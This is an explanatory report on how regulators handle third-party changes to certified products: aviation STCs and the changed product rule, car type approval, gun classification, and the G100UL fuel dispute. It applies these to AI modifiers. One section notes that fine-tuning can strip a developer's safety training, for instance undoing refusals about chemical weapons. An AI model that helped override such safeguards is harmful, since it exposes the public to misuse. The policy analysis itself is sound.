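# Supplemental Type Certificates and Other Rules for Third-Party Modification of Certified Products

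## Certified products and the people who change them

A supplemental type certificate (STC) is a regulator's approval of a major change to an already approved design for an aircraft, engine or propeller. The company that makes the change can hold the certificate, even if it had no part in the original design. Road-vehicle law and firearms law have other ways of dealing with a *modifier*, meaning any person or company other than the maker that changes a product that met the rules when the maker sold it. A similar situation arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where people retrain models that someone else developed and build software around them.

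In a recent example from aviation, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) converted the Boeing 777-300ER airliner into a freighter with a capacity of 100 tons. IAI announced in 2025 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Israel's civil aviation authority had approved the conversion. When GE's leasing arm handed over the first aircraft, GE (2020) wrote that IAI would add a cargo door on the main deck, plug the windows, reinforce the fuselage and fit a rigid barrier to hold the cargo back in a crash. According to Air Cargo News, structural work began in 2021 and the first flight took place in March 2023. IAI had hoped for Israeli approval by the end of 2022, but it came more than two years later.

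Owners put up with this because a converted jet is cheap. It costs about a third as much as a comparable new freighter, according to IAI's *The Big Twin That Revolutionizes Cargo Operations*, which is marketing material. Aviation Week's *Mammoth Receives 777-200LRMF Freighter Approval From FAA* reports that a second company other than Boeing, the aircraft's designer, has since received an STC for a different version of the 777.

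### How products lawfully reach the market

With aircraft, the regulator approves the design. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, sets out the American procedure. The applicant first submits a *type design*, which consists mainly of the drawings and specifications that define the product, along with the dimensions, materials and processes that determine its strength. The applicant also submits test reports and calculations. Most aircraft must also be flown for at least 150 hours to show that everything works reliably, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a turbine engine of a type new to certified aircraft. Once the applicant has shown that the test aircraft matches its drawings, nobody may alter the aircraft before the FAA tests it unless the FAA agrees.

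The FAA must then find that the design meets the applicable safety rules, or compensates in some other way for any it doesn't meet, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If so, it issues a *type certificate*, the approval on which an STC later builds. The certificate includes the type design and the operating limitations, so the FAA has approved one particular configuration. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, for which it must conform to the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation.

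European regulators treat cars similarly, through a process called *type approval*. According to a European Commission explainer republished by EUbusiness, the maker supplies a dozen or more pre-production cars that are equal to the final product. Testers check them against rules on matters such as braking, lighting, crash performance and emissions. If the cars pass, a national authority approves the type, and every car built to it comes with a certificate of conformity that allows the owner to register it. Since September 2020, each member state must also test at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered vehicles, to catch makers whose cars on the market fall short of the rules. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says that the authority records the product's specification and that "only that specification is approved."

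In the United States, a new car model needs an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it goes on sale, but it needs no such approval for safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards. Under *self-certification*, the maker certifies that each vehicle complies and must by law use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2014). According to its *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA checks compliance afterwards by buying some models each year from ordinary dealerships and paying independent laboratories to test them. A failure sets off an investigation, which can end in a recall.

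No federal agency in the United States has to approve the safety of an ordinary gun's design before a dealer sells it. Instead, federal statutes classify weapons by their physical features and how they work, and the class determines who may own a weapon and on what terms. A rifle with a barrel shorter than 16 inches is more tightly controlled than the same rifle with a longer barrel. A gun that fires more than one shot for a single function of the trigger is legally a machine gun.

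In all these systems, the main judgement concerns the product as first sold. This is practical because at the point of sale one company is responsible for the product and thousands of copies share one design, so a regulator can learn a lot from testing a few of them. NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers so that they match what a customer could buy. After sale, the copies belong to many different owners, who change them in different ways and seldom have a test laboratory.

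### What a later change does to the approval

An inspector cannot look at the new part alone and assume the rest of the product keeps its approval, because a change in one place can alter how the product behaves in another. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), a proposal to tighten the rules on changed designs, the FAA noted that a change can affect areas that nobody touched. An applicant therefore has to show that the whole altered product complies. It can rely on the original proof for an area only if the change has not undermined that proof.

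IAI's conversion of a smaller jet, the Boeing 737, shows how this happens. The work listed in FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificate* (2017) for the 737-700 is mostly predictable, such as a cargo door and a reinforced floor, but it also includes moving the primary static port, an opening in the aircraft's skin through which its instruments sense outside air pressure to work out altitude. Under the European regulator's 2024 certificate for the closely related 737-800, converted aircraft lose their approval to fly at the reduced vertical spacing that airliners use at high altitude, unless a separate approved modification restores it. The regulator gives no reason in the certificate, but that approval depends on very accurate altimeters, so the moved port is a likely reason. Converted aircraft also lose the special approval that twin-engine jets need for long flights far from any airport, so an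 owner who wants a cargo plane cannot assume that the aircraft will keep its existing approvals.

An STC, as defined in the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, approves both the modification and its effect on the original design. But two modifications that are each fine alone can conflict when installed together. The FAA leaves that check to the installer, who must determine that IAI's conversion will not interact badly with earlier modifications on the same aircraft. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, warns its members that a modification can change an aircraft's weight limits, climb rate or stall speed, and that they must adjust their flight planning accordingly.

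In 1997 the FAA complained that manufacturers kept making small changes to old designs until the newest model differed substantially from the one the agency had first examined. No single change looked large enough to require a new certification, so many newly built aircraft did not have to meet recent safety standards.

The mechanism is simpler for cars and guns. A certificate of conformity records that a car matched its approved type when it left the factory, but it doesn't cover later changes, such as a garage's work on the engine. An American manufacturer's self-certification has the same limit. A gun's legal classification, by contrast, changes when the gun does, so an owner who fits a shorter barrel to a rifle may immediately put it in a different class. Everything people did on the basis of the old class is then out of date, including the terms on which the dealer sold the gun.

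### Two kinds of harmful change

Some changes do harm by adding capability or load. The product's safety features may all be in place and working, but the maker designed them for lighter demands. The FAA describes a case from the early 1950s in which an applicant converted a popular single-engine, four-passenger light aircraft to twin engines. The regulator of the day approved the change as an amendment to the original certificate, but recognised that the second engine had made the aircraft considerably more complex and had greatly affected its handling. A *conversion device*, a part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, adds capability more crudely.

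Other changes do harm by removing a safeguard. The standard example is the *defeat device*, a part or piece of software that bypasses or disables a vehicle's emission controls. As the Commission explains it, European law covers any design element that senses factors such as speed or temperature and uses them to weaken the emission controls in conditions drivers can expect in normal use, with an exemption where the engine needs protection from damage. A manufacturer can build in such a device, or a modifier can add one later. The modified car may drive just as it did before but emit more pollution.

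One change can do both, as when new engine software raises a car's power and switches off its emission controls. It is still worth keeping the two apart, because they call for different checks. If a modifier has added capability, someone has to work out what the product can now do and whether the old protections are adequate for it, and that may take tests that nobody ran on the original. If a modifier has removed a safeguard, repeating the original test will usually reveal it. (A defeat device that recognises the test and behaves itself for the duration is the awkward exception.)

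Many modifications leave a product safer or more useful than its maker left it, so rules on modification can do harm by being too strict as well as too lax. In 1957, for example, regulators relaxed a rule on transport aircraft to encourage the replacement of piston engines with turboprops, which are turbine engines that drive a propeller, because the change could make aircraft considerably safer and more reliable. The FAA also acknowledged that if every altered aircraft had to meet all the latest standards, some applicants would give up on changes that would have improved safety.

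### AI models and their modifiers

AI developers train models, and other people adapt them. A few terms are needed to describe how.

A *base model* is the model that a modifier starts from. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has served as the base model for many others. A model's *weights* are the very large set of numbers that hold what it learned in training and determine how it responds.

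*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on new data, which changes its weights. A medical software company might fine-tune a general language model on several thousand discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the right form.

*Scaffolding* is software around a model that lets it do more without changing its weights. A language model alone can write a computer program but can't run it. If a modifier adds a tool that runs the program and a loop that feeds any error messages back to the model, the combined system can keep correcting the program until it runs.

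An *open-weight model*, such as Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and fine-tune it as they please, and the developer has no practical way to see what they do with it or to get the copy back.

With *hosted access*, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Outsiders can build scaffolding around a hosted model, and some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. But requests and fine-tuning jobs go through the developer's servers, so the developer can set terms, watch for abuse and cut off customers.

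The two kinds of harmful change carry over to AI fairly directly. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, find that modifiers can increase the risk from a model by improving its capabilities or by compromising its developer's safety features. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier could then override that training. A modifier can increase risk without meaning any harm, because an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can be just as useful to someone with a bad one. The danger may be greater if the base model is already highly capable or its weights are public.

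Williams and colleagues are just as clear that modification by others has benefits. The companies that build base models are unlikely to have the capacity, or the knowledge of fields such as healthcare, to adapt them to every use, so much of the technology's value depends on other people doing it.

They worry about a gap in the law. Governments have started to place duties on the developers of base models but have paid much less attention to modifiers, whose changes could make those duties ineffective. The gap is hard to close, partly because modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world. Many of them also know too little about the base model to judge how their changes have affected it, while its developer cannot foresee every change that someone might make. The paper's case studies from other industries include aircraft modification, a natural comparison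 because aviation regulators have spent decades approving changes by companies that did not design the original aircraft. But an aircraft is large and has to go into a hangar for the work, while a modifier can copy and alter an open-weight model in private. The question is which of the mechanisms that regulators use for changed aircraft, vehicles and firearms could work for AI models that other people fine-tune or build tools around.

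## How aviation sorts changes by size

Aviation regulators decide how much proof a change needs based on its size. Under American rules, every change is either *minor* or *major*. A major change may also be *significant*, and a very large one is *substantial*. The work required of a company ranges from very little for a minor change to certifying the aircraft again almost from the beginning for a substantial one.

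For most changes in between, the FAA's classification mainly affects the *certification basis*, the list of safety rules, with their dates, that a particular design or change must meet. The dates matter because the FAA keeps amending its rules, usually without making owners rebuild older aircraft. A company may save a lot of money if its change only has to meet the rules as they stood on the original dates, so it cares how the FAA classifies the change.

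### Why the classes exist

Before the early 1940s, a company that wanted to fit a different engine to an aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the current rules. According to the FAA, this wasn't much of a burden at first, because the rules had barely changed since the original approval. Once technology and the rules began to change quickly, a company with a better engine might have to bring the rest of an old aircraft up to much newer standards. This discouraged even safety improvements, so the FAA's predecessor began to require a new certificate only for extensive changes.

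Regulators then had to decide what counted as extensive, and they changed their minds more than once. In the early 1950s they let a single-engine light aircraft become a twin under its original certificate. They then wrote a rule that any change in the number of engines needed a new certificate, even if it made the aircraft simpler. They also required a new certificate for a change to engines that worked on a different principle, such as from piston engines to turboprops. The 1957 relaxation allowed companies to make that swap on transport aircraft under the old certificate if they met certain later rules for turbine-powered aircraft.

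The rule on the number of engines didn't work well either. In the 1980s the FAA exempted three applicants who wanted to convert the Boeing 727 from three engines to two. In 1985 it let another applicant replace the two piston engines of the Grumman Albatross, an amphibious aircraft, with four turboprops. The FAA agreed that the new engines should make the Albatross safer, and that redesigning systems that had worked well for years would be expensive and might not improve safety. In each case it set the condition that everything the conversion affected had to meet current rules. By 1997 the FAA had concluded that the number of engines was a poor test by itself, and it proposed to make this condition a general rule.

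### Minor or major

Federal aviation regulations (Title 14, section 21.93) class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A new cabin reading lamp that weighs the same and draws the same power as the old one would normally be minor. Fitting skis to a light aircraft is major, according to a list of examples in the *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written by a mostly industry committee that advises the FAA on these rules.

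For a minor change, a company can get approval by any method the FAA accepts, without first submitting its supporting data. For a major change, it must show that the altered aircraft meets the certification basis. If the company doesn't hold the type certificate, it also needs an STC.

### Significant or not significant

Under Section 21.101, a major change and every area of the aircraft it affects must by default meet the rules in force on the day the company applies. But if the FAA finds the change is not significant, the company may use older versions of those rules, generally as far back as the ones in the existing type certificate.

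A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not retain its *general configuration* or its *principles of construction*. General configuration means the basic layout, including the position of the wings and the type of landing gear. Principles of construction are the materials and manufacturing methods of the main structure. Under the committee's proposed definition, building an entire wing from composite instead of metal would count, but changing the material of an individual part would not.

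A change is also automatically significant if the *assumptions used for certification* no longer hold. Regulators find an aircraft safe for particular uses and conditions, so a change that departs from these can be significant even if the aircraft looks much the same. Pressurising a cabin, for example, puts loads on the fuselage that the original tests didn't cover. Reducing a helicopter's crew for instrument flight from two pilots to one is also significant, because it changes the remaining pilot's workload. The FAA committee complained that this trigger is hard to apply consistently to changes outside the FAA's published examples. It also reported a perception that people use it as a "wild card" to class changes as significant.

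The FAA's examples for small aeroplanes, which the committee reprinted, show how similar two changes on opposite sides of the line can be:

| Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|
| Converting a passenger aircraft to a freighter and adding a cargo door | Converting it to a freighter without changing the basic fuselage structure |
| Fitting floats | Fitting skis |
| Adding a turbocharger that changes the engine's power range or operating limits | Adding a turbocharger that improves performance at altitude or on hot days within the existing limits |
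| Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure | Replacing one type of metal with another |
| Changing to electronic "fly-by-wire" flight controls | Fitting thicker control cables along the same route |

A conversion like IAI's 777 freighter, with its new door on the main deck, would presumably be significant as well.

Even when a change is significant, areas of the aircraft that it does not affect can stay under the old rules, so the company has to find out how far the effects reach. In 2026 the committee proposed a procedure in which the company would mark each part of the aircraft as directly affected, indirectly affected, unaffected or undetermined, and would have to resolve every undetermined part before it finished its certification plan.

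Suppose the company fits a new wing. The wing is directly affected. The piece of fuselage that holds it is unaltered but indirectly affected, because it now carries different loads. Further along the fuselage, it may be unclear whether the structure is affected, so the company could attach strain gauges and fly the aircraft. Where the readings match those from the original aircraft, the fuselage can stay under the old rules. If the company doesn't investigate, or gets no clear answer, it must treat the part as affected.

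Some effects of a modification are harder to see. If a company adds a wireless access point, the committee would have it examine any older flight-critical component that shares a data connection with the access point, since an attacker might get from one to the other.

### Substantial or not substantial

Under section 21.19 of the eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a change needs a new certificate if it is so extensive that the FAA requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The section refers to changes in design, power, thrust or weight but gives no figures. According to FAA guidance, a change is this extensive when most of the existing proof of safety does not apply to the changed product.

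Moving an aircraft's wings from the top of the fuselage to the bottom is a standard example of a substantial change. So is replacing a small aeroplane's propeller engines with jets. Replacing its piston engines with the same number of turboprops is significant but not substantial, so the original certificate can still cover the modified aeroplane.

After a substantial change, the entire aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of application, including in areas the company did not intend to change. An outside modifier can no longer use an STC and in effect does the original manufacturer's job. The new certificate may also bring stricter limits on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. The committee warned in its first report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), that these limits alone could prevent some companies from improving an aircraft's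 safety or usefulness.

It is hard to replace this judgement with a single number. The committee found that the thrust of the Piper J-3 Cub, a light aircraft, had almost tripled under one type certificate. Airbus's single-aisle airliners gained about 30% in weight and thrust with no airframe or system changes beyond a longer fuselage. Neither case required anything close to a complete new investigation. But the committee also reported that limited guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that in some cases nobody had considered section 21.19 at all.

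### Small changes that add up

Before the reform of 2000, a company changing an aircraft could usually choose between the rules in the existing certificate and the current ones. The FAA could add requirements for novel features that the old rules didn't cover, but it could not apply newer rules simply to make the product safer.

In 1997 the FAA gave two examples of how much a design could change as a result, without naming either aircraft. A jet airliner had become about 40% longer and 92% heavier than the original model through a series of amendments to its certificate. A smaller aircraft with two piston engines had acquired turboprops, a longer and taller fuselage, different landing gear and a modified wing, and its maximum take-off weight had risen by 42%. Companies other than the certificate holder had made most of these changes, using STCs. There was also a commercial complaint, because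 a manufacturer with a completely new design had to meet later standards than a competitor that kept updating an old one.

The *changed product rule*, which the FAA adopted in 2000, made the latest rules the default for significant changes. The FAA applied it to STCs as well as to manufacturers' amendments. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have avoided the newer rules by applying for an STC.

The rule also requires the FAA to consider a change together with all the relevant changes that came before it. In an example from the FAA committee's 2024 report, a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft to fit another row of seats, which makes it 9% heavier. It then updates the cockpit displays, and later adds another 10% in weight. The FAA would have to judge the last step as a 19% increase, because the aircraft's structure is still certified under the original model's rules. If the manufacturer had brought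 the structure up to the latest rules along the way, the FAA would count only the weight added since then.

After a significant change, older rules still apply to areas the change does not affect. In affected areas, a company can keep an older rule if the FAA finds that meeting the new one would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. The committee gave the example of an airliner with a new engine and a recently tightened rule on system safety. The new engine controls would meet the new rule, but existing systems that needed only small adaptations could keep the old one because redoing the analysis would add little safety.

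The FAA sometimes attaches conditions to such an exception, such as keeping a design feature that gives some of the protection the new rule would have. If a later repair or modification weakens that protection, the exception lapses. Modifiers therefore need to know which features an exception depends on. In 2019 a joint review of the 737 MAX by several aviation authorities recommended that the FAA define these conditions and explain their purpose, and the committee was still proposing a definition in 2026.

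The FAA made a reasonable case for exceptions in 2000. It argued that forcing changes on a well-understood design with a good record made little sense, and that redesigning unaffected areas could introduce new problems. But a good record is better evidence about an aircraft that stays the same than about one that keeps changing. The exceptions therefore depend heavily on the company correctly identifying what its change affects.

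### The review after the 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and raised the question of whether regulators had allowed too much change under an old certificate. In 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to re-examine the process. The FAA formed a working group with other countries' authorities, and the group proposed changes to both the rule and its guidance in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). In 2024 the FAA set up the advisory committee to consider those proposals.

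The committee's December 2024 report made 14 recommendations. The most concrete was a test for substantial changes, under which an airliner would need a new certificate if it met at least three of these five criteria:

- a change to its main physical layout or overall construction, such as a different wing position or an all-composite airframe
- a large change to its structure, such as more than 40% in fuselage length or 30% in wing area
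- extensive changes to the architecture of its critical systems, or to how the crew interacts with them
- engines that work on a different principle
- a change of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight

Helicopters would have somewhat lower thresholds. The test would not yet apply to small aeroplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats.

This would make decisions more predictable, but the threshold is high. The airliner that the FAA complained about in 1997 would easily meet the weight criterion. It was about 40% longer, which might or might not meet the structural one. On those figures alone it would meet at most two of the five criteria, so it would need a new certificate only if its layout, systems or engines had also changed enough. The committee also wanted to exempt some changes regardless of size, including safety fixes and conversions to oversize freighters.

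The result also depends on what the changed aircraft is compared with. Companies have usually compared it with the version they are about to modify, so a series of modest changes might never look substantial. The regulators' working group wanted them to use a *reference type design*, meaning the original design or a later version that was itself fully investigated. The FAA committee was generally against using a separate reference. It acknowledged that many existing products would already be near or over the threshold, and asked that these products be allowed to grow by up to another 10% in measures such as thrust, weight and wing area.

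In July 2026 the FAA committee delivered a second report, with 27 further recommendations. It now defined a substantial change as a significant change that makes a product so different from its reference type design that little or none of the old compliance data is usable, and the company must demonstrate compliance again almost in full. As a compromise on the reference, the committee proposed letting a company nominate a later version of an aircraft, but only if the whole aircraft met the rules as they stood on a single date, with no older versions of the rules for difficult areas.

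The compromise addressed one of several objections from the regulators' working group, which includes the FAA and foreign authorities. The group had also objected that the committee let companies weigh cost and practicality while deciding which areas a change affected. The regulators thought a company should first establish what its change affects, and only then ask for an exception if compliance would be impractical. The committee agreed and rewrote its procedure.

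The working group and the committee disagreed about whether a new safety rule can make a change significant. The working group argued that it can. If regulators have raised the standard for cockpit warning systems, for example, and a company then redesigns the cockpit, the assumptions behind the original approval may no longer be good enough. The committee replied that regulators had never used the rule this way, and that different authorities would reach different answers. It also warned that a single new rule could force a company to meet the latest version of every rule for the affected area, which might make a safety upgrade too expensive. It proposed instead that the FAA apply a newer rule wherever it finds the older one inadequate. That would deal with the cockpit example if the FAA was willing to make such findings, but it leaves more to the agency's judgement.

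Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 accepted the 2026 report as written, six accepted it with comments or exceptions, and one did not vote. Most members represent manufacturers or their trade associations, so the vote shows that industry found the proposals acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that the thresholds are strict enough.

As of 5 June 2026, the FAA had not changed the rule, and the 2000 version of section 21.19 was still in force. Broderick had reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency was aiming for the end of 2025. Instead, the FAA gave the committee more tasks in July 2025 and later extended its term to 15 July 2026, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026).

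As part of the reform, a 2024 law directs the FAA to let the public comment before it grants an exception on the ground that a newer rule is impractical. The FAA must publish a final rule within three years, according to a paper on the Environmental Protection Agency's website (EPA 2024). If the period runs from the law's passage, it ends in May 2027.

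## How an outside company gets an aircraft change approved

A major change that is not substantial does not require a new type certificate. Under section 21.113 of the FAA rules, the company that holds the aircraft's existing type certificate can either amend it or apply for an STC. Anyone else must apply for an STC.

The FAA's *Guide for Obtaining a Supplemental Type Certificate* (2007), which the agency still cited in 2026, describes the process from early talks about the design to the certificate holder's duties once modified aircraft are flying.

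### From application to certificate

Suppose a small company wants to sell an extra fuel tank that fits in the baggage compartment of a light aircraft. It would first talk to its local FAA certification office, preferably before modifying anything. Staff would explain the process and look for anything in the design that is new to them.

The company then submits an application form and a *certification plan*. The plan describes the change and explains how the company will show that the change meets each rule, including which tests it will run and when. It also names any private specialists who will approve work on the FAA's behalf.

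The FAA appoints a project manager and a team, which may include engineers, test pilots, manufacturing inspectors, and inspectors who consider how people will operate and maintain the modified aircraft. One of the first jobs is to settle the certification basis. On some larger projects, the FAA writes an *issue paper* recording its position and the company's, and the conclusion they reach becomes the official certification basis.

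Before official testing starts, the FAA team must be satisfied that completing the plan successfully would prove compliance. The company must also write a step-by-step procedure for each test, with pass and fail criteria, and get it approved in advance. This makes it harder to choose the criteria after seeing the results.

The company next submits its drawings and calculations, for example to show that the baggage floor can hold a full tank in a hard landing. The FAA approves the company's data but keeps no list of approved formulas or software, so the company has to show that the data are valid even if it used a well-known method.

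A *conformity inspection* checks that test parts match the drawings, since tests prove little if they don't. The company inspects every test part and signs a statement that it matches the design, and an FAA inspector or an authorised private specialist checks the most important ones. In a *compliance inspection*, an engineer compares the installed design with the safety rules. For the tank, the engineer might check that the fuel lines run well away from anything that could ignite the fuel.

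The company first flies the modified aircraft itself, under an experimental airworthiness certificate, and reports the results. If the FAA wants to verify them, its staff assess the risks of the test flights and inspect the aircraft. FAA pilots, or specialists acting for the agency, then fly it to check its performance and handling. They also judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as how easy the equipment is to use.

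Finally, the company needs documents for the people who will fly and maintain the aircraft. The tank changes the aircraft's weight and range, so the pilot needs a supplement to the flight manual. If the company doesn't publish new range and fuel consumption figures, the supplement must forbid pilots to use the old ones. Mechanics need instructions for maintaining the tank and any part of the aircraft it affects. Once the FAA has accepted all this, it issues the STC.

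The guide gives no typical duration because the time needed depends on the project's complexity. The FAA may also make an applicant wait before it starts work on the project. IAI's 777 freighter took about four years from the start of structural work to approval. A simple change to a light aircraft should need far less testing than the 777 conversion.

### Responsibility for the whole altered aircraft

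Section 21.115 makes the applicant responsible for the whole altered aircraft. The company would have to show that its tank is strong and doesn't leak, and that the aircraft is still safe with the tank full, empty or partly full, since the fuel's weight affects the aircraft's balance.

But the company would not have to test the propeller again if the tank had no effect on it. An STC legally consists of the approval of the change together with the type certificate the FAA issued earlier, so the original proof still counts for the propeller.

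The rule puts outsiders at a disadvantage because the original maker has the drawings and test reports. An outsider may have to measure the aircraft and run tests to reconstruct what the maker already knows.

### Who does the checking

The FAA has too few staff to examine everything, so it relies on *delegated approval*, in which it authorises private people and companies to act on its behalf. Some of these delegates are engineers who approve data and witness tests, and others inspect parts. Some organisations can run whole projects and issue STCs themselves, under a procedures manual that the FAA has approved.

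During planning, the FAA team decides which parts of a project it will handle directly. It always keeps certain decisions, such as writing special requirements for novel features and judging whether an unconventional design is as safe as one that meets the usual rule. It may delegate most of the rest, depending on how critical each item is and how experienced the applicant and its delegates are.

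An applicant can also agree with the FAA to run a project as independently as possible under a senior delegate's supervision. Even then, the FAA sets the certification basis, accepts the maintenance instructions and makes the findings on noise and emissions. It also approves the flight manual supplement and signs the certificate.

Delegation lets the FAA spend its limited time on the hardest questions. But delegates usually work for the applicant or charge it a fee, a conflict of interest that drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX crashes.

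The European Union relies more on the applicant's own organisation. Under its Part 21 certification rules, a company that wants an STC must normally hold a *design organisation approval*, although there are simpler routes for some small aircraft. Before granting this approval, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the company's staff and procedures, including how it checks its own designs. EASA can then allow an experienced company to approve certain major changes itself. The company does this under its own approval, whereas an American delegate acts for the FAA.

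If a European applicant relies on data from the original maker, the maker must also confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to cooperate on keeping the modified aircraft safe. An applicant that can produce all the data itself doesn't need this.

### From one aircraft to thousands

A *one-only* STC covers a single aircraft, which the FAA identifies by serial number. The drawings don't have to be good enough for anyone to make the parts again. A *multiple* STC covers two or more aircraft and does require drawings of that quality. FAA inspectors also check that the company can produce the same result each time. The holder can then apply for approval to manufacture the parts.

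The FAA lists STCs in a public database, but an aircraft owner can't use one without the holder's permission. Section 21.120 requires the holder to give that permission in writing. In practice, the permission is part of what the holder sells.

Someone also has to approve the work on each aircraft. According to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), an authorised mechanic or repair station must confirm that the STC applies to that aircraft, make the alteration and record it. If the change is major, a mechanic with additional inspection authority must sign it off and report it to the FAA.

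Some owners can avoid an STC by getting a *field approval*, in which an inspector at a local FAA office approves an alteration to one aircraft. The FAA gives its inspectors a flow chart and a list of examples to help them decide which alterations need an STC. A field approval suits an owner with an unusual request better than a company that wants to sell hundreds of kits.

An outside company can also use a multiple STC to correct a weakness in aircraft already flying. For example, many older Airbus AS350 helicopters had fuel tanks that could rupture and feed a fire in an otherwise survivable crash. The American companies StandardAero and Robertson Fuel Systems developed a crash-resistant replacement tank and obtained an STC for it, so operators could reduce the risk without buying new helicopters.

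### Unleaded petrol and approved model lists

The largest recent use of the STC process involves a change of fuel. Most of the roughly 222,000 piston-engined aircraft on the US register use a leaded petrol called 100LL. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency found that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. Congress has directed the FAA to help phase out leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska.

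When the FAA approves an aircraft or engine, it specifies which fuels the product may use. Switching to another fuel is therefore a design change, even if no parts change. A fuel company can apply for an *approved model list*, which covers many models under one STC, so that it doesn't have to apply separately for each model.

The company must still show that every model on the list complies with the rules, but it doesn't have to test them all. It can also use analysis, or argue that a model is similar enough to one it has tested. This makes long lists feasible, but their reliability depends on those judgements of similarity.

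General Aviation Modifications Inc. (GAMI), a private company in Oklahoma, used this route for its unleaded fuel, G100UL. The FAA approved the fuel for a limited number of engines in July 2021. In September 2022, after GAMI had worked on the approval for more than 12 years, the agency extended it to every spark-ignition piston engine in its database (General Aviation News, *GAMI unleaded fuel approved for all general aviation aircraft*, 2022). The approval also covers nearly all the aeroplanes that use those engines. GAMI was still seeking approval for helicopters in mid-2026.

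Swift Fuels, a competitor, has gained approval in smaller steps. In September 2024 the FAA approved its fuel, 100R, for one Lycoming engine and the two versions of the Cessna 172 that use it. In July 2026 Swift announced an extension to more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models. The company estimates that these aircraft use about 56% of the leaded fuel consumed in the United States (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*).

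The new list is long, but according to the FAA, it covers the same aircraft that could already use UL94, an unleaded fuel with a lower octane rating. Many high-performance engines, which need high octane to avoid damage, are not on it yet. Swift expects to finish getting those approved in early 2028.

Foreign regulators can validate an FAA approval instead of repeating the whole investigation. *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA validation has extended the FAA's approvals of 100R to more aircraft and engines in Europe.

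Even if an aircraft is on the list, the pilot must get permission from Swift to use its STC before using the fuel. Walsh notes that those who bought the company's UL94 approval receive the new one free. The aircraft then needs a new label by the fuel filler, a supplement to its operating handbook and a logbook entry. For some aircraft and fuels, a mechanic may also have to adjust the ignition timing or replace parts of the fuel system.

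### The dispute over G100UL

Several aircraft manufacturers have refused to endorse the unleaded fuel G100UL despite the FAA's approval. Cirrus, a maker of light aircraft, issued an advisory in June 2024 after sealant came loose in the fuel tank of an aircraft that had used the fuel. Cirrus' *Aviation Fuel Landscape Update* (2025) added that laboratory tests coordinated with the FAA, and observations of aircraft in use, had shown damage to seals that could make aircraft unsafe. Cirrus did not approve G100UL or any other unleaded fuel for its SR series.

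GAMI suggested that the sealant in the original case had failed for a reason other than the fuel, and pointed out that nobody had inspected the tank before the aircraft started using G100UL. According to AVweb's *GAMI Responds To Cirrus G100UL Service Advisory*, GAMI also said it had used G100UL in its own Cirrus SR22 for 14 years without trouble.

Michael Luvara, a Californian mechanic, ran his own tests and reported that the fuel damaged paint in some circumstances, and that new nitrile rubber O-rings swelled beyond their certified limits after five or six days submerged in it. AVweb's *Cirrus Airworthiness Concerns Raised With G100UL* reports that Luvara also pointed to a Cirrus whose owner reported serious damage to its composite structure. GAMI's founder, George Braly, inspected that aircraft and said the damage was only cosmetic. He also said he could not reproduce Luvara's results.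 But GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with ones made of more resistant materials, so the concern about nitrile has some basis.

It is hard to tell from individual leaks how often G100UL is to blame. AVweb's *Textron Keeps G100UL Off Approved Fuel List, Wants More Testing* describes a leak on an aircraft that AOPA was using to test the fuel. Investigators traced it to a patch on a 46-year-old fuel bladder and concluded that the fuel had nothing to do with it. In another case, the tanks were already seeping before the owner switched to G100UL. The FAA has not settled the question. It notes that tank sealant can fail for several reasons, including how the surface underneath was prepared, and in March 2025 it asked users of unleaded fuels to report more of their experiences.

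The evidence so far suggests that G100UL can damage some materials under some conditions. It doesn't show how common such damage is in normal use, or whether leaded fuel would do less damage to the same ageing tanks.

Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, objected that the STC process had given neither Textron nor its engine suppliers the chance to run the wide-ranging tests they wanted. GAMI replied that tests the FAA had approved and witnessed had already disproved the claims against its fuel, and that every certified spark-ignition aeroplane could legally use it.

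Piper, another maker, said it didn't know enough about the fuel's chemistry to judge how it would interact with Piper's fuel systems. Phelps, in *Piper Issues Letter Citing Non-Approval Of STC'd Fuel*, quotes the company's explanation that it has more than 75,000 aircraft in service, with many different tanks, seals and pumps used over the decades. That is a reasonable worry about a list that relies partly on similarity, because two aircraft of the same model can have different materials in their fuel systems, and later repairs may have added others.

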